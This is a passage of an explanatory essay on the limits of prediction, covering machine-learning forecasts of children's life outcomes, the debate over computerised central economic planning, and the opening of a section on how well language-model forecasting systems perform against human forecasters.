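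The organisers held the competition in 2017, before they had released the data from age 15. They chose six outcomes at that age: the child's average school grade, the child's grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. Teams received these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The organisers hid some of the answers until the end so that nobody could tune a model to them. The task was still easier than real forecasting, because the models could learn from other children who had already turned 15.

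In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them made with machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model's typical error is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so an R² of 0.2 means the error is only 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for every child. With an R² of 0.05, the error is 2.5% smaller.

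The organisers also tested a simple model with four predictors chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best submissions did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

The teams used many different methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. All the teams also made large errors on the same few families, often those of children with unusually high or low grades. So the choice of algorithm was probably not the main problem. As with the two solubility networks, the agreement could also mean that all the models missed the same things.

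In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tested whether the six outcomes were unusually difficult to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a regression on the single best predictor was only 0.01.

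Some outcomes were much more predictable, mostly because they change slowly. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other and 0.53 for household income, but a single predictor for each reached 0.58 and 0.53. Machine learning predicted height with an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for the best single predictor, the child's sex. A simple model that used both sex and the child's height relative to others at age 9 also reached 0.62.

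### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the causes by interviewing 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, so could not steer the conversation towards an explanation.

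They divide prediction error into two parts. Let Y be a child's outcome, X everything measured about the child, and f(X) the model's prediction. Let m(X) be the average outcome of all children in the population with exactly the same measurements. Then

Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)]

Among children with the same measurements, the first bracket averages zero and the second is constant. Their product therefore also averages zero, and squaring both sides gives

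average of (Y − f(X))² = average of (Y − m(X))² + average of (m(X) − f(X))²

Lundberg and colleagues call the first term on the right irreducible error, because no model that uses only these measurements can reduce it. They call the second term learning error. In an invented example, four children have identical measurements and later get average grades of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Their mean is 3, and the irreducible error is 0.5. If a model predicts 2.6 for all of them, it adds a learning error of 0.4², or 0.16, for a total error of 0.66.

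Most of the stories from the interviews concern irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly, after the last measurements were taken when she was 9. Her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. A boy called Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but he spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The survey asked about that term, when his average grade was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15.

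In other cases, the survey had missed something that already existed. One girl, Lola, had a mother who was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. Lola's grade average was 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. Another girl, Hennessey, had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In fact, they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

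Learning error is harder to see in any one child's story. Suppose a caregiver's job loss harms a child's grades only if the family has no savings and no relatives nearby. The survey may have recorded all three facts, but if only five families in the training data fit this pattern, a model cannot reliably learn it. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that with only 1,000 variables, a model that allows every pair to interact has 500,500 quantities to estimate. The Challenge had 2,121 families to learn from. Data on more families would reduce only learning error. Adding variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn.

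The interviews cannot show how large each part is. Nobody could observe m(X), because almost certainly no two families gave the same answers to thousands of questions. Explanations given in hindsight may also be wrong. For example, Bella's grades might have fallen even if her father had lived.

As with the face-down cards, which error counts as irreducible depends on the measurements, and here also on the choice of outcome. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) criticises any fixed division of error into reducible and irreducible parts, because better data keep moving the boundary. For example, if the survey had averaged Charles's grades over several terms, his one bad term would have mattered much less. Consistent with this, Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for outcomes that combined several survey answers and 0.02 for the rest.

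### Predictions from richer records

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argued in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with more detailed data. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a salary payment, a new job or a hospital diagnosis. The events came from Danish government registers, which recorded them to the day for millions of people from 2008 to 2015.

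In one test, the model had to predict which adults aged 55 or younger would die in the four years from January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a measure of correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than the baselines, which included life tables and simpler neural networks.

This result is consistent with the Challenge. Death within four years is a different outcome from a teenager's grades, and the model used hospital records that bear directly on it. The score is also on a different scale. It is a correlation, and squaring it gives a rough equivalent of R², about 0.17, which is no higher than the best results for grades. The conversion is imprecise, partly because the researchers adjusted the score for people whose fate was unknown. In the five clearest cases of people dying after the model had placed them in a low-risk group,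 the causes were two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack.

A Dutch competition allows a fairer comparison of survey and government register data because it used both to predict the same outcome. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicted with the share of its predicted births that happened. A perfect model scores 1.

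The best model trained on the survey, with known outcomes for only 987 people, had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.59 for the best model trained on the registers, with about 4 million people. Part of this difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. Adjusting for this lowered the survey model's score to 0.63. The survey model also made smaller errors than the register model when both made predictions for the same people.

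The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A register can record a move to a larger house, but not whether the person plans to have children. A model that used only the answers to those questions scored 0.64, before any adjustment.

More advanced models did not predict better. A transformer based on life2vec and a language model fine-tuned on life histories both scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below a model built from decision trees, which scored 0.59. Teams submitted these models in 2024, so the result may not hold for today's much stronger language models.

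Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, had more success with a language model. They trained it on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey, with the events described in words. They then cut off a person's history at a random point and had the model predict what would happen next. It predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%, so most of its advantage was in timing.

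This question is also easier than those in the Challenge because some events follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. When Liu and colleagues used the model to predict when a particular future event would happen, it was off by 4.2 years on average.

| What the models predicted | Time ahead | Best score | Gain over a simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades at 15, US survey | 6 years | R² about 0.2 | slight, over four predictors |
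| 484 outcomes at 15, US survey (median) | 6 years | R² 0.03 | 0.01, over one predictor |
| Death, Danish registers | 4 years | correlation 0.41 | 11%, over several baselines |
| Birth of a child, Dutch survey | 3 years | F1 0.76 | 0.12, over stated intentions |
| Birth of a child, Dutch registers | 3 years | F1 0.59 | 0.40, over basic demographics |
| Next event and age, German survey | until the next event | 35.3% correct | 20 points, over decision trees |

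The gain in F1 was largest for the Dutch registers, largely because the baseline was weak. The demographic baseline scored 0.19 because it predicted a birth only when the estimated probability was above 50%, while several teams had tuned this threshold to raise their F1. Predicting a birth for every resident would have scored 0.26.

### Chance or missing measurements?

One explanation for the poor predictions is that chance plays a large part in people's lives. Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate its role in births by simulating a population in which trying to have a child depends only on age, partnership and intentions. Chance then determines when a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy succeeds and whether contraception fails. A model given all three factors scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception.

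A calculation shows why even this model makes mistakes. Suppose a couple has a 5% chance each month of conceiving a child who will be born. To have the child within three years, they must conceive in roughly the first 27 months. About 25% of such couples (0.95²⁷) will not, although nothing measurable distinguishes them from the others at the start.

The best real model scored 0.76, so this kind of chance explains only part of its error. The simulated ceiling may be too low, because medical tests could detect some of the fertility differences that the simulation treats as luck, or too high, because the simulation leaves out separations, changes of mind and lost jobs. Sivak and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the role of chance overall.

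Dramatic events such as the death of Bella's father can explain little of the overall error, because they are rare. Suppose one child in fifty loses a parent between the ages of 9 and 15, and this lowers the child's average grade by half a point. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, these deaths account for only about 1% of the variance in grades. If chance explains most of the variance that the Challenge's models missed, a great many events must contribute, including small ones like Charles's term in the basement. Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026), in *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, review research containing thousands of estimates of how random events affect people's later lives. Researchers could combine such estimates with data on how often each event happens to work out how much of the variance chance explains.

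The other explanation is that researchers measured the wrong things. The Dutch competition supports this, since one question about people's plans improved predictions more than millions of extra records did. But Lundberg and colleagues found no similar question that would have greatly improved the predictions of grades. The details that mattered, such as Lola's neighbour, were different in each family, and a survey would need a huge number of questions to cover them all.

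The Challenge probably also had too few families. When Sivak and colleagues cut the register data to the size of the survey, the best model's score fell from 0.59 to 0.50. But adding people beyond about 100,000 brought marginal gains, so a larger sample would have helped the Challenge's models only up to a point.

The evidence therefore supports a mixture of these explanations, though nobody has measured the proportions, which probably vary with the outcome. More computation can reduce only learning error, and Cantrell and colleagues gained very little from using thousands of models per outcome. A far more capable AI might learn more from the same answers by drawing on wider knowledge of how lives unfold, but it still could not tell from a survey at age 9 which term Charles would spend in the basement.

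Outcomes are much easier to predict for groups than for individuals. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* reports that average lifespan differs by roughly three years between social groups, while lifespans within each group vary by more than 25 years. A government can plan for the average without knowing when any particular person will die.

### What a decisive study would need

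Researchers cannot repeat a child's life from age 9 to 15 to see how differently it could have gone, whereas meteorologists can rerun a weather model. Asking a family the same question twice can reveal errors in its answers, but not how much the child's life could have varied. Researchers can instead compare children who seem alike, but they find fewer matches as they measure more, since even twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers.

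A better study would follow several hundred thousand children and link government records to repeated surveys. Researchers would measure each outcome more than once to estimate the measurement error, and record their predictions before the outcomes were known. They would hide the predictions from families and teachers, who might otherwise act on them. They could then separately vary the number of children, the set of variables and how far ahead they predict, while keeping the outcomes, scoring methods and simple baselines the same.

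If prediction errors keep falling as researchers add new kinds of measurement, earlier studies measured the wrong things. If errors fall mainly when researchers predict less far ahead, events after the measurements were the main cause. If neither helps much, chance becomes the more likely explanation, though the study may still have left out a useful measurement.

Helping a child does not always require a long-range prediction. Charles's mother noticed his bad term and stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered. This is feedback control, and a school that checks grades every term can do something similar without predicting which pupils will struggle in six years. Feedback is less useful for an eviction, because the family has already lost its home by the time anyone observes it.

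## Economic planning: can a computer replace the market?

A government can plan pensions using the average lifespan, but getting the right ball bearings to a tractor factory before the harvest takes more detailed information than an average. Under central planning, one authority decides what an economy produces, how and for whom. In a market economy, firms and households make most of these decisions separately, using prices to compare their options. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether central planning could work as well as a market, and since the 1960s the argument has also been about computers.

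### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the dispute with a 1920 article claiming that a socialist economy could not make rational choices about production. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, defend planning but set out Mises's argument in detail. Mises accepted that people can judge consumer goods directly, and that a farmer living alone can weigh hunting against grazing. A railway is harder to judge, because its steel, land and labour could serve many other purposes. Market prices express these as a single cost. If the state owns every mine and mill, nobody buys or sells steel, so it has no market price and planners can't tell whether a tunnel is cheaper than a longer route.

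The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce prices for materials and machines, and the managers of state firms would choose the cheapest methods at those prices. The board would raise the price of steel if steel ran short and lower the price if steel piled up. This is feedback control, so the board does not have to solve any equations in advance. In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange argued that a computer could now solve the equations almost at once, which made the market look like an outdated calculating device.

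Friedrich Hayek had already given a reason why a fast computer might not be enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much economic knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Nobody collects such facts in one office, and they soon go out of date. In a market, when a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know about the mine. Hayek and later Austrian economists added that some knowledge is skill that people can't put into words, and that some does not exist until people act, as when a firm finds out whether customers want a new product by selling it.

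Planners would have to measure the numbers that go into the equations and then compute a solution. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, the economist Don Lavoie later read the debate as showing that the computing problem is irrelevant, because planners could never get the numbers to set up the equations. Cottrell and Cockshott disagree, and argue that advances in computing make effective planning possible. The two problems can be examined separately, starting with a plan whose numbers are all known.

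### A plan for two goods

In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a method, now called linear programming, for making such plans. Suppose a workshop makes towels and coats. A towel takes 1 metre of cloth and 1 hour of labour, and a coat takes 2 metres and 4 hours. The workshop has 100 metres of cloth and 160 hours of labour, and the planner values a towel at 2 points and a coat at 5.

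| Plan | Cloth used | Labour used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 towels | 100 metres | 100 hours | 200 |
| 40 coats | 80 metres | 160 hours | 200 |
| 40 towels and 30 coats | 100 metres | 160 hours | 230 |

The mixed plan is the best possible. The workshop could produce 1.5 more points with one more metre of cloth, or 0.5 more points with one more hour of labour. Economists call these figures shadow prices, and the planner can use them to judge a new product without recalculating the whole plan. An apron that takes 1 metre and 2 hours uses resources worth 2.5 points, so the workshop should make it only if it is worth more than that.

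The calculation therefore produces prices for cloth and labour without a market, which Mises had thought impossible. But it starts from values for towels and coats that somebody had to choose. If a coat is worth 9 points instead of 5, the best plan is 40 coats and no towels. Kantorovich avoided this difficulty by having planners fix the proportions of the goods in advance and maximise the total, according to *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012). The planners then have to choose the proportions instead of the values.

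### Twelve million products

Shalizi, a statistician, estimated how long it would take to plan a whole economy this way. For n quantities to choose, m limits on resources and a permitted error ε, the best general guarantee at the time was a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε)

If n and m both grow a thousandfold, the work grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion.

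The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983. In 2012, good software on a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate quantity for each product in each place. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and even under the one-second assumption, a single plan would take about a thousand years. Having planners calculate only prices and letting firms trade at them would not help, because no known method finds the best prices with much less work.

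That estimate scales up from a 2012 desktop, which could do roughly 10¹¹ operations a second. The largest supercomputers now do more than 10¹⁸. If the smaller problem takes three minutes on the desktop, the larger one would take such a supercomputer about a week, provided its processors could share the work perfectly. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi doubted that they could. Processors can share work easily only if the problem splits into nearly separate parts, but in an economy almost everything competes for the same labour.

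In 1990, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott proposed a calculation that needs much less computing, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. It works backwards from a list of desired goods. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. Delivering 100 tonnes of steel requires 50 tonnes of coal, which requires 5 more tonnes of steel, which requires 2.5 more tonnes of coal. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal.

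The work is proportional to the number of goods multiplied by the average number of inputs per good. With 12 billion entries, a hundred inputs each and thirty rounds, a desktop could finish in about six minutes. Shalizi replied that adding up what a plan requires is much easier than choosing the plan. In the workshop, this method would show that 40 towels and 30 coats need 100 metres and 160 hours, but not whether another plan would be better. It also assumes that planners have already chosen one way of making each good.

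Cottrell and Cockshott's scheme does not need Kantorovich's optimum. Planners measure the cost of each good by the labour time that goes into it, and consumers' choices guide what gets made. Shalizi's estimate is therefore a strong argument against finding the best plan for every good and place, but a weak one against finding a workable plan and correcting it. Mises had objected that labour time leaves out scarce natural resources and treats all kinds of labour as alike, and a computer would not fix either fault.

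A later exchange shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. In 2013, Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers together would take 10.5 quintillion years to distribute 80,000 goods among 6 billion people according to their preferences. Cottrell answered in 2021 that a better method would take a single supercomputer about five minutes. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, accept that the original method was inefficient but object that Cottrell's ignores how goods affect each other's value. A baseball, for example, is worth more to someone who owns a bat. If every pair of goods can interact, the work grows with the square of the number of goods. By their formula, evaluating everyone's satisfaction just once takes about 10²⁰ operations, or two minutes on a machine a thousand times faster than the one Cottrell assumed.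 They conclude that today's supercomputers are still too slow, because a real economy has far more goods and the computers would need too much electricity.

But most pairs of goods hardly affect each other. If each good interacted with only a hundred others, the amount of arithmetic would fall 800-fold. Learning people's preferences is a much bigger obstacle. With 80,000 goods there are 3.2 billion pairs, and a person answering a question about one pair every second, day and night, would need about a century. Cwik and Engelhardt set this problem aside by assuming that planners already know everyone's preferences.

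### The algorithm of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes it as settling one of the two big open questions in optimization. The best earlier methods ran in polynomial time but were only weakly polynomial, so the number of arithmetic steps could also grow with the number of digits in the data. If planners recorded the labour in a coat as 4.0127 hours instead of 4, such a method might need more steps. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of steps depends only on how many quantities and constraints there are.

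This is a major result in mathematics, but it changes little for planners. High precision already took little extra computation: in Shalizi's formula, reducing the permitted error from a thousandth to a millionth only doubles the work. Most of the work comes from the number of goods, and the running time of a strongly polynomial algorithm can still grow as a high power of that number. An exact solution also helps little if the labour figures are wrong by 5%.

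Better algorithms could still remove much of the computing problem. A method whose computing time grew only in proportion to the number of goods would cut Shalizi's estimate from a thousand years to about 17 minutes. Known lower bounds suggest that no method could scale better than that, and Shalizi saw no reason in 2012 to expect one that scaled so well.

Linear programming also assumes that the ten-thousandth coat costs as much to make as the first. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost the same whether it carries one passenger or a hundred, and a plan can only include whole flights. Such fixed costs generally make the best plan much harder to find. In October 2026, OpenAI also made progress on hard problems of this general kind. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a new algorithm for the standard problem of satisfying many logical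 conditions at once. Its running time grows more slowly than experts had thought possible, but still faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a million unknowns, the improvement would make almost no practical difference.

### What planners could measure

The Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, drew up balance sheets comparing expected supply and uses for roughly 2,000 groups of products, rather than calculating an optimal plan. *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes how planners worked these out by hand, and quotes a researcher who spent 90% of the time cleaning data. A shortage of steel meant raising the targets for coal and ore, which then caused other shortages, and the staff had time for only a few rounds of corrections. They made the main plan once a year and amended it as shortages appeared. The groups were also very broad, since they covered 12 million products, so the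 supply of steel could match its uses on the balance sheet even if a factory had the wrong kind.

The figures came from factory managers, whose careers depended on them. Beating a target usually meant a higher target the next year, so managers had good reason to understate what their factories could do. Suppose the manager of the workshop reports that a coat takes 5 hours instead of 4. The computer then calculates a plan of 60 towels and 20 coats, worth 220 points. The workshop needs only 140 of its 160 hours to meet this target, and the country gets 10 points less than it could have. The plan is correct for the numbers the planner received, and the planner can't tell from those numbers that the report was false. According to Shalizi, mathematicians can allow for random errors in a plan's data, but have no good way of dealing with lies.

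Honest reports could also mislead planners. Factories made sheet steel too heavy when their target was in tonnes and too thin when it was in square metres. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), about the partly fictional *Red Plenty*, notes that a manager judged by quantity does better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. It describes this as a smaller problem for the Soviet economy than getting materials to the right place.

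Small exaggerations in reported growth compound over the years, and averaging reports from thousands of factories cannot remove them when nearly all the factories have a reason to exaggerate. Official statistics implied that Soviet national income grew about 90-fold between 1928 and 1985. In 1987, the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin estimated that it had grown only six- or seven-fold. Reported growth averaging about 8% a year, when true growth was a little over 3%, is enough to produce that gap. Their estimate is itself uncertain, because they had to reconstruct it from the same flawed records.

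Chile tried a faster system under President Salvador Allende. From 1971, the British management scientist Stafford Beer led Project Cybersyn, which linked state-run factories to a computer in Santiago by telex. Each factory was to send about ten figures every day, such as its output, its stock of raw materials and the number of absent workers. The computer compared them with past values and flagged unusual changes. The alarm went to higher officials only if the factory failed to fix the problem within an agreed time. The system required no complete plan and may have given managers less reason to hide trouble.

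According to the historian Eden Medina, only about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined to some degree by May 1973, and the military coup in September ended the project. The project's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and officials used the telex machines to direct the few hundred trucks still running. This is good evidence for the value of fast communication but provides little evidence about the software, which had almost no part in it.

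### When people react to the model

Planners with perfect records can still make mistakes, because people may change their behaviour once someone acts on a model of it. A talk published by Edge contrasts people with the atmosphere and the genome, which do not react to being modelled. Many people who know how a business measures them try to change the result, as website owners do to rank higher on Google.

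The economist Robert Lucas made a more general point in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A statistical relationship found under one policy may disappear under another, because people's expectations depend on the policy. Suppose unemployment follows this rule:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years, people expect inflation of 2%. Unemployment is 5% when inflation matches that expectation, and half a point lower for each point that inflation exceeds it. A government that sees only these data might decide to hold inflation at 6% to bring unemployment down to 3%. This works at first. Once people expect 6%, inflation no longer exceeds expectations, so unemployment returns to 5% while inflation remains three times as high as before.

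The government's statistics were accurate. Its mistake was model error, because the model left out expectations, so more data from the old policy would only have made it more confident. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what they can do, in the hope that these stay the same when policy changes. It is less clear how often this problem matters. In a 1995 survey of published tests, Neil Ericsson and John Irons found little evidence that the problem had affected the relationships economists used, perhaps because most policy changes are small or people are slow to notice them.

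Computer scientists study a related problem called performative prediction, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave it a precise form in 2020. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the distribution of data that results once people react to it. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ*)

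A stable model is the best model for the behaviour it causes, so retraining it on new data from that behaviour would not change it.

Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast θ of next year's price of pork. If the forecast is high, farmers raise more pigs and the price falls, so that

actual price = 12 − 0.5θ

A forecast of 10 leads to a price of 7. If the ministry then uses each price as its next forecast, the following prices are 8.5, 7.75 and 8.125. They approach 8, the stable point, where the forecast equals the price it produces (12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8). If farmers react more strongly, so that the price is 20 − 1.5θ, the stable point is still 8, but repeated correction moves the price further from it. A forecast of 9 leads to a price of 6.5, then 10.25, then 4.6, then 13.1.

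Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when people's reaction is weak enough compared with how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. In this example, with squared error as the loss, the price must change by less than one unit for each unit of change in the forecast. A ministry that knew the farmers' rule could announce 8 straight away and be right. A published forecast can therefore be correct even after people react to it, although no forecast can be correct for the lamp wired to contradict its screen. But the ministry can measure the farmers' reaction only by publishing forecasts and watching what happens, and farmers may react differently once they understand how the ministry works.

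A stable forecast may also be less accurate than another that moves people into more predictable behaviour. Even an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the ministry could predict the price correctly every year while farmers go bankrupt at that price.

### Planning inside firms

Large parts of a market economy already run on plans. Shalizi recounts a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture would be green, because most people work inside organisations where managers give instructions. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski used Walmart and Amazon to argue that planning can work on an enormous scale.

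They contrast Walmart with Sears, a retailer whose chairman divided it into more than thirty competing units starting in 2008. The units fought over money and advertising, and Sears went bankrupt in 2018. But Sears was also losing customers to online shops, so this one failure is weak evidence against internal markets.

Firms show that software can coordinate huge numbers of products, but they avoid some of a national planner's hardest problems. A firm can compare a coat with a towel by the profit it earns on each. It also buys cloth at prices that reflect what other buyers would pay, and it can drop a product that is too hard to plan. According to Shalizi, profit gives a firm a goal that is "both unambiguous and blinkered", whereas a national planner has to choose goals for the whole economy.

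Firms also receive distorted reports. In 1997, Hau Lee and colleagues described how Procter & Gamble found that babies used nappies at a steady rate while distributors' orders swung widely. Each shop and wholesaler had adjusted its orders to its own forecast, which magnified small changes. When goods are scarce, buyers may also order more than they need, hoping to get a larger share. Suppliers can reduce these swings by measuring sales at the till instead of orders. This works partly because a sale costs the customer money and is harder to exaggerate than an order.

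### What AI could add

The best recent case for planning with AI relies more on AI's ability to gather knowledge than on its ability to calculate. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI can turn local and unspoken knowledge into data that a central office can use, which weakens one of Hayek's reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. A system that can read maintenance logs, watch a machine being repaired and question every worker in ordinary language could collect much that Soviet planners' forms did not. It could also update its plan daily, whereas Gosplan took a year. Most of this would help a large company at least as much as a government, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly expect more centralised firms.

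In a 2022 paper, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce tested a different kind of AI planner, which sets taxes in a simulated economy. Both the planner and the simulated workers learned by trial and error. The planner found taxes that balanced equality and output better than a standard formula from economics. The workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The experiment shows that a planner can learn to cope with some gaming, but this one could train over millions of simulated years, which no real government can do.

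Critics reply that faster processing does not create the missing data. Cwik and Engelhardt cite work by Karras Lambert and Tate Fegley that applies Mises's argument to AI, and a reply by Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela that stresses that economic knowledge is fleeting and depends on context. For instance, no database contains the true cost of a way of making cement that nobody has tried. This objection is strongest for new products and methods, and weaker for routine supplies such as hospital gloves, where last month's use is a good guide to next month's.

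The people whose work the AI plans would have AI too, and a factory manager could use it to invent consistent false records that would be hard for the planner's AI to detect. Independent measurements, such as electricity meter readings and the weight of deliveries on arrival, would help more than further analysis of the manager's own figures.

Some economic planning requires very little data about individual products. Shalizi gives the example of central banks, which set a few prices and leave most other decisions to markets. A central bank can change its interest rate, watch inflation and employment, and change the rate again a few weeks later. It still depends on a model of how people will respond, but it doesn't have to know how many coats each city needs.

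## World events: how well language models forecast

A government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy may be unable to correct a mistake later, as a central bank can with interest rates, so it needs to know in advance how likely an attack is. Until recently, only people could make such forecasts. Language models can now make them too, usually as part of a "bot" that searches the news, gets probabilities from one or more models and combines them. In about three years, the best of these systems have become roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months, but nobody has yet shown that they can do clearly better.

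### The Brier score

One event can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, so researchers average scores over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and right scores 0.

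Even a perfect forecaster cannot score 0 on uncertain events. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, and nothing that anyone could find out beforehand would narrow this down. A perfect forecaster says 0.7, which scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. For an event with true chance p, the perfect forecaster's average score is

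p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A forecaster who instead says f scores p(1 − p) + (f − p)² on average. As in the predictions of children's lives, the first term is irreducible and the second is due to the forecaster's own error. When the true chance is 70%, saying 80% raises the average score only from 0.21 to 0.22, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly better one. Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on events with a 70% chance but less than 0.05 on events with a 95% chance.

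### How far ahead people can forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over almost two decades. According to Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) showed that the experts weren't much good at prediction and that confident pundits did worst. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

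The decline is slower for some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

Skill also makes a difference. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and found a small group of consistently accurate "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

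### Why tests on past questions mislead

The quickest way to test a model's forecasting is to ask about events that have already happened, but the answers may be in its training data. Developers can choose events from after the training data ends, but *ForecastBench* (2024) points out that they often don't know the exact end date. A search tool restricted to old pages may also reveal the answer by returning a page that somebody updated later.

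Small leaks can affect how a system compares with human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, discusses the AIA Forecaster, a system that scored 0.108 on past questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. If a system that matched the superforecasters found the answers to 3% of the questions, its score would fall from 0.111 to 0.108.

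Hindsight also affects which questions people ask. Someone writing questions today about last year knows which stories became important, so asking whether a particular small bank would fail hints that something happened to it. Newer models also have an unfair advantage over older ones, even without leaks. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, acknowledges that a model trained closer to the events has better background information and can search more precisely.

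Live tests avoid these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answer. However, researchers have to wait for the events, and a bot can still copy what other forecasters are saying.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test with 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are generated automatically from public data. For example, one type of question is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a particular 30-day period. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are. One of these was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel, including at least one death, by a certain date.

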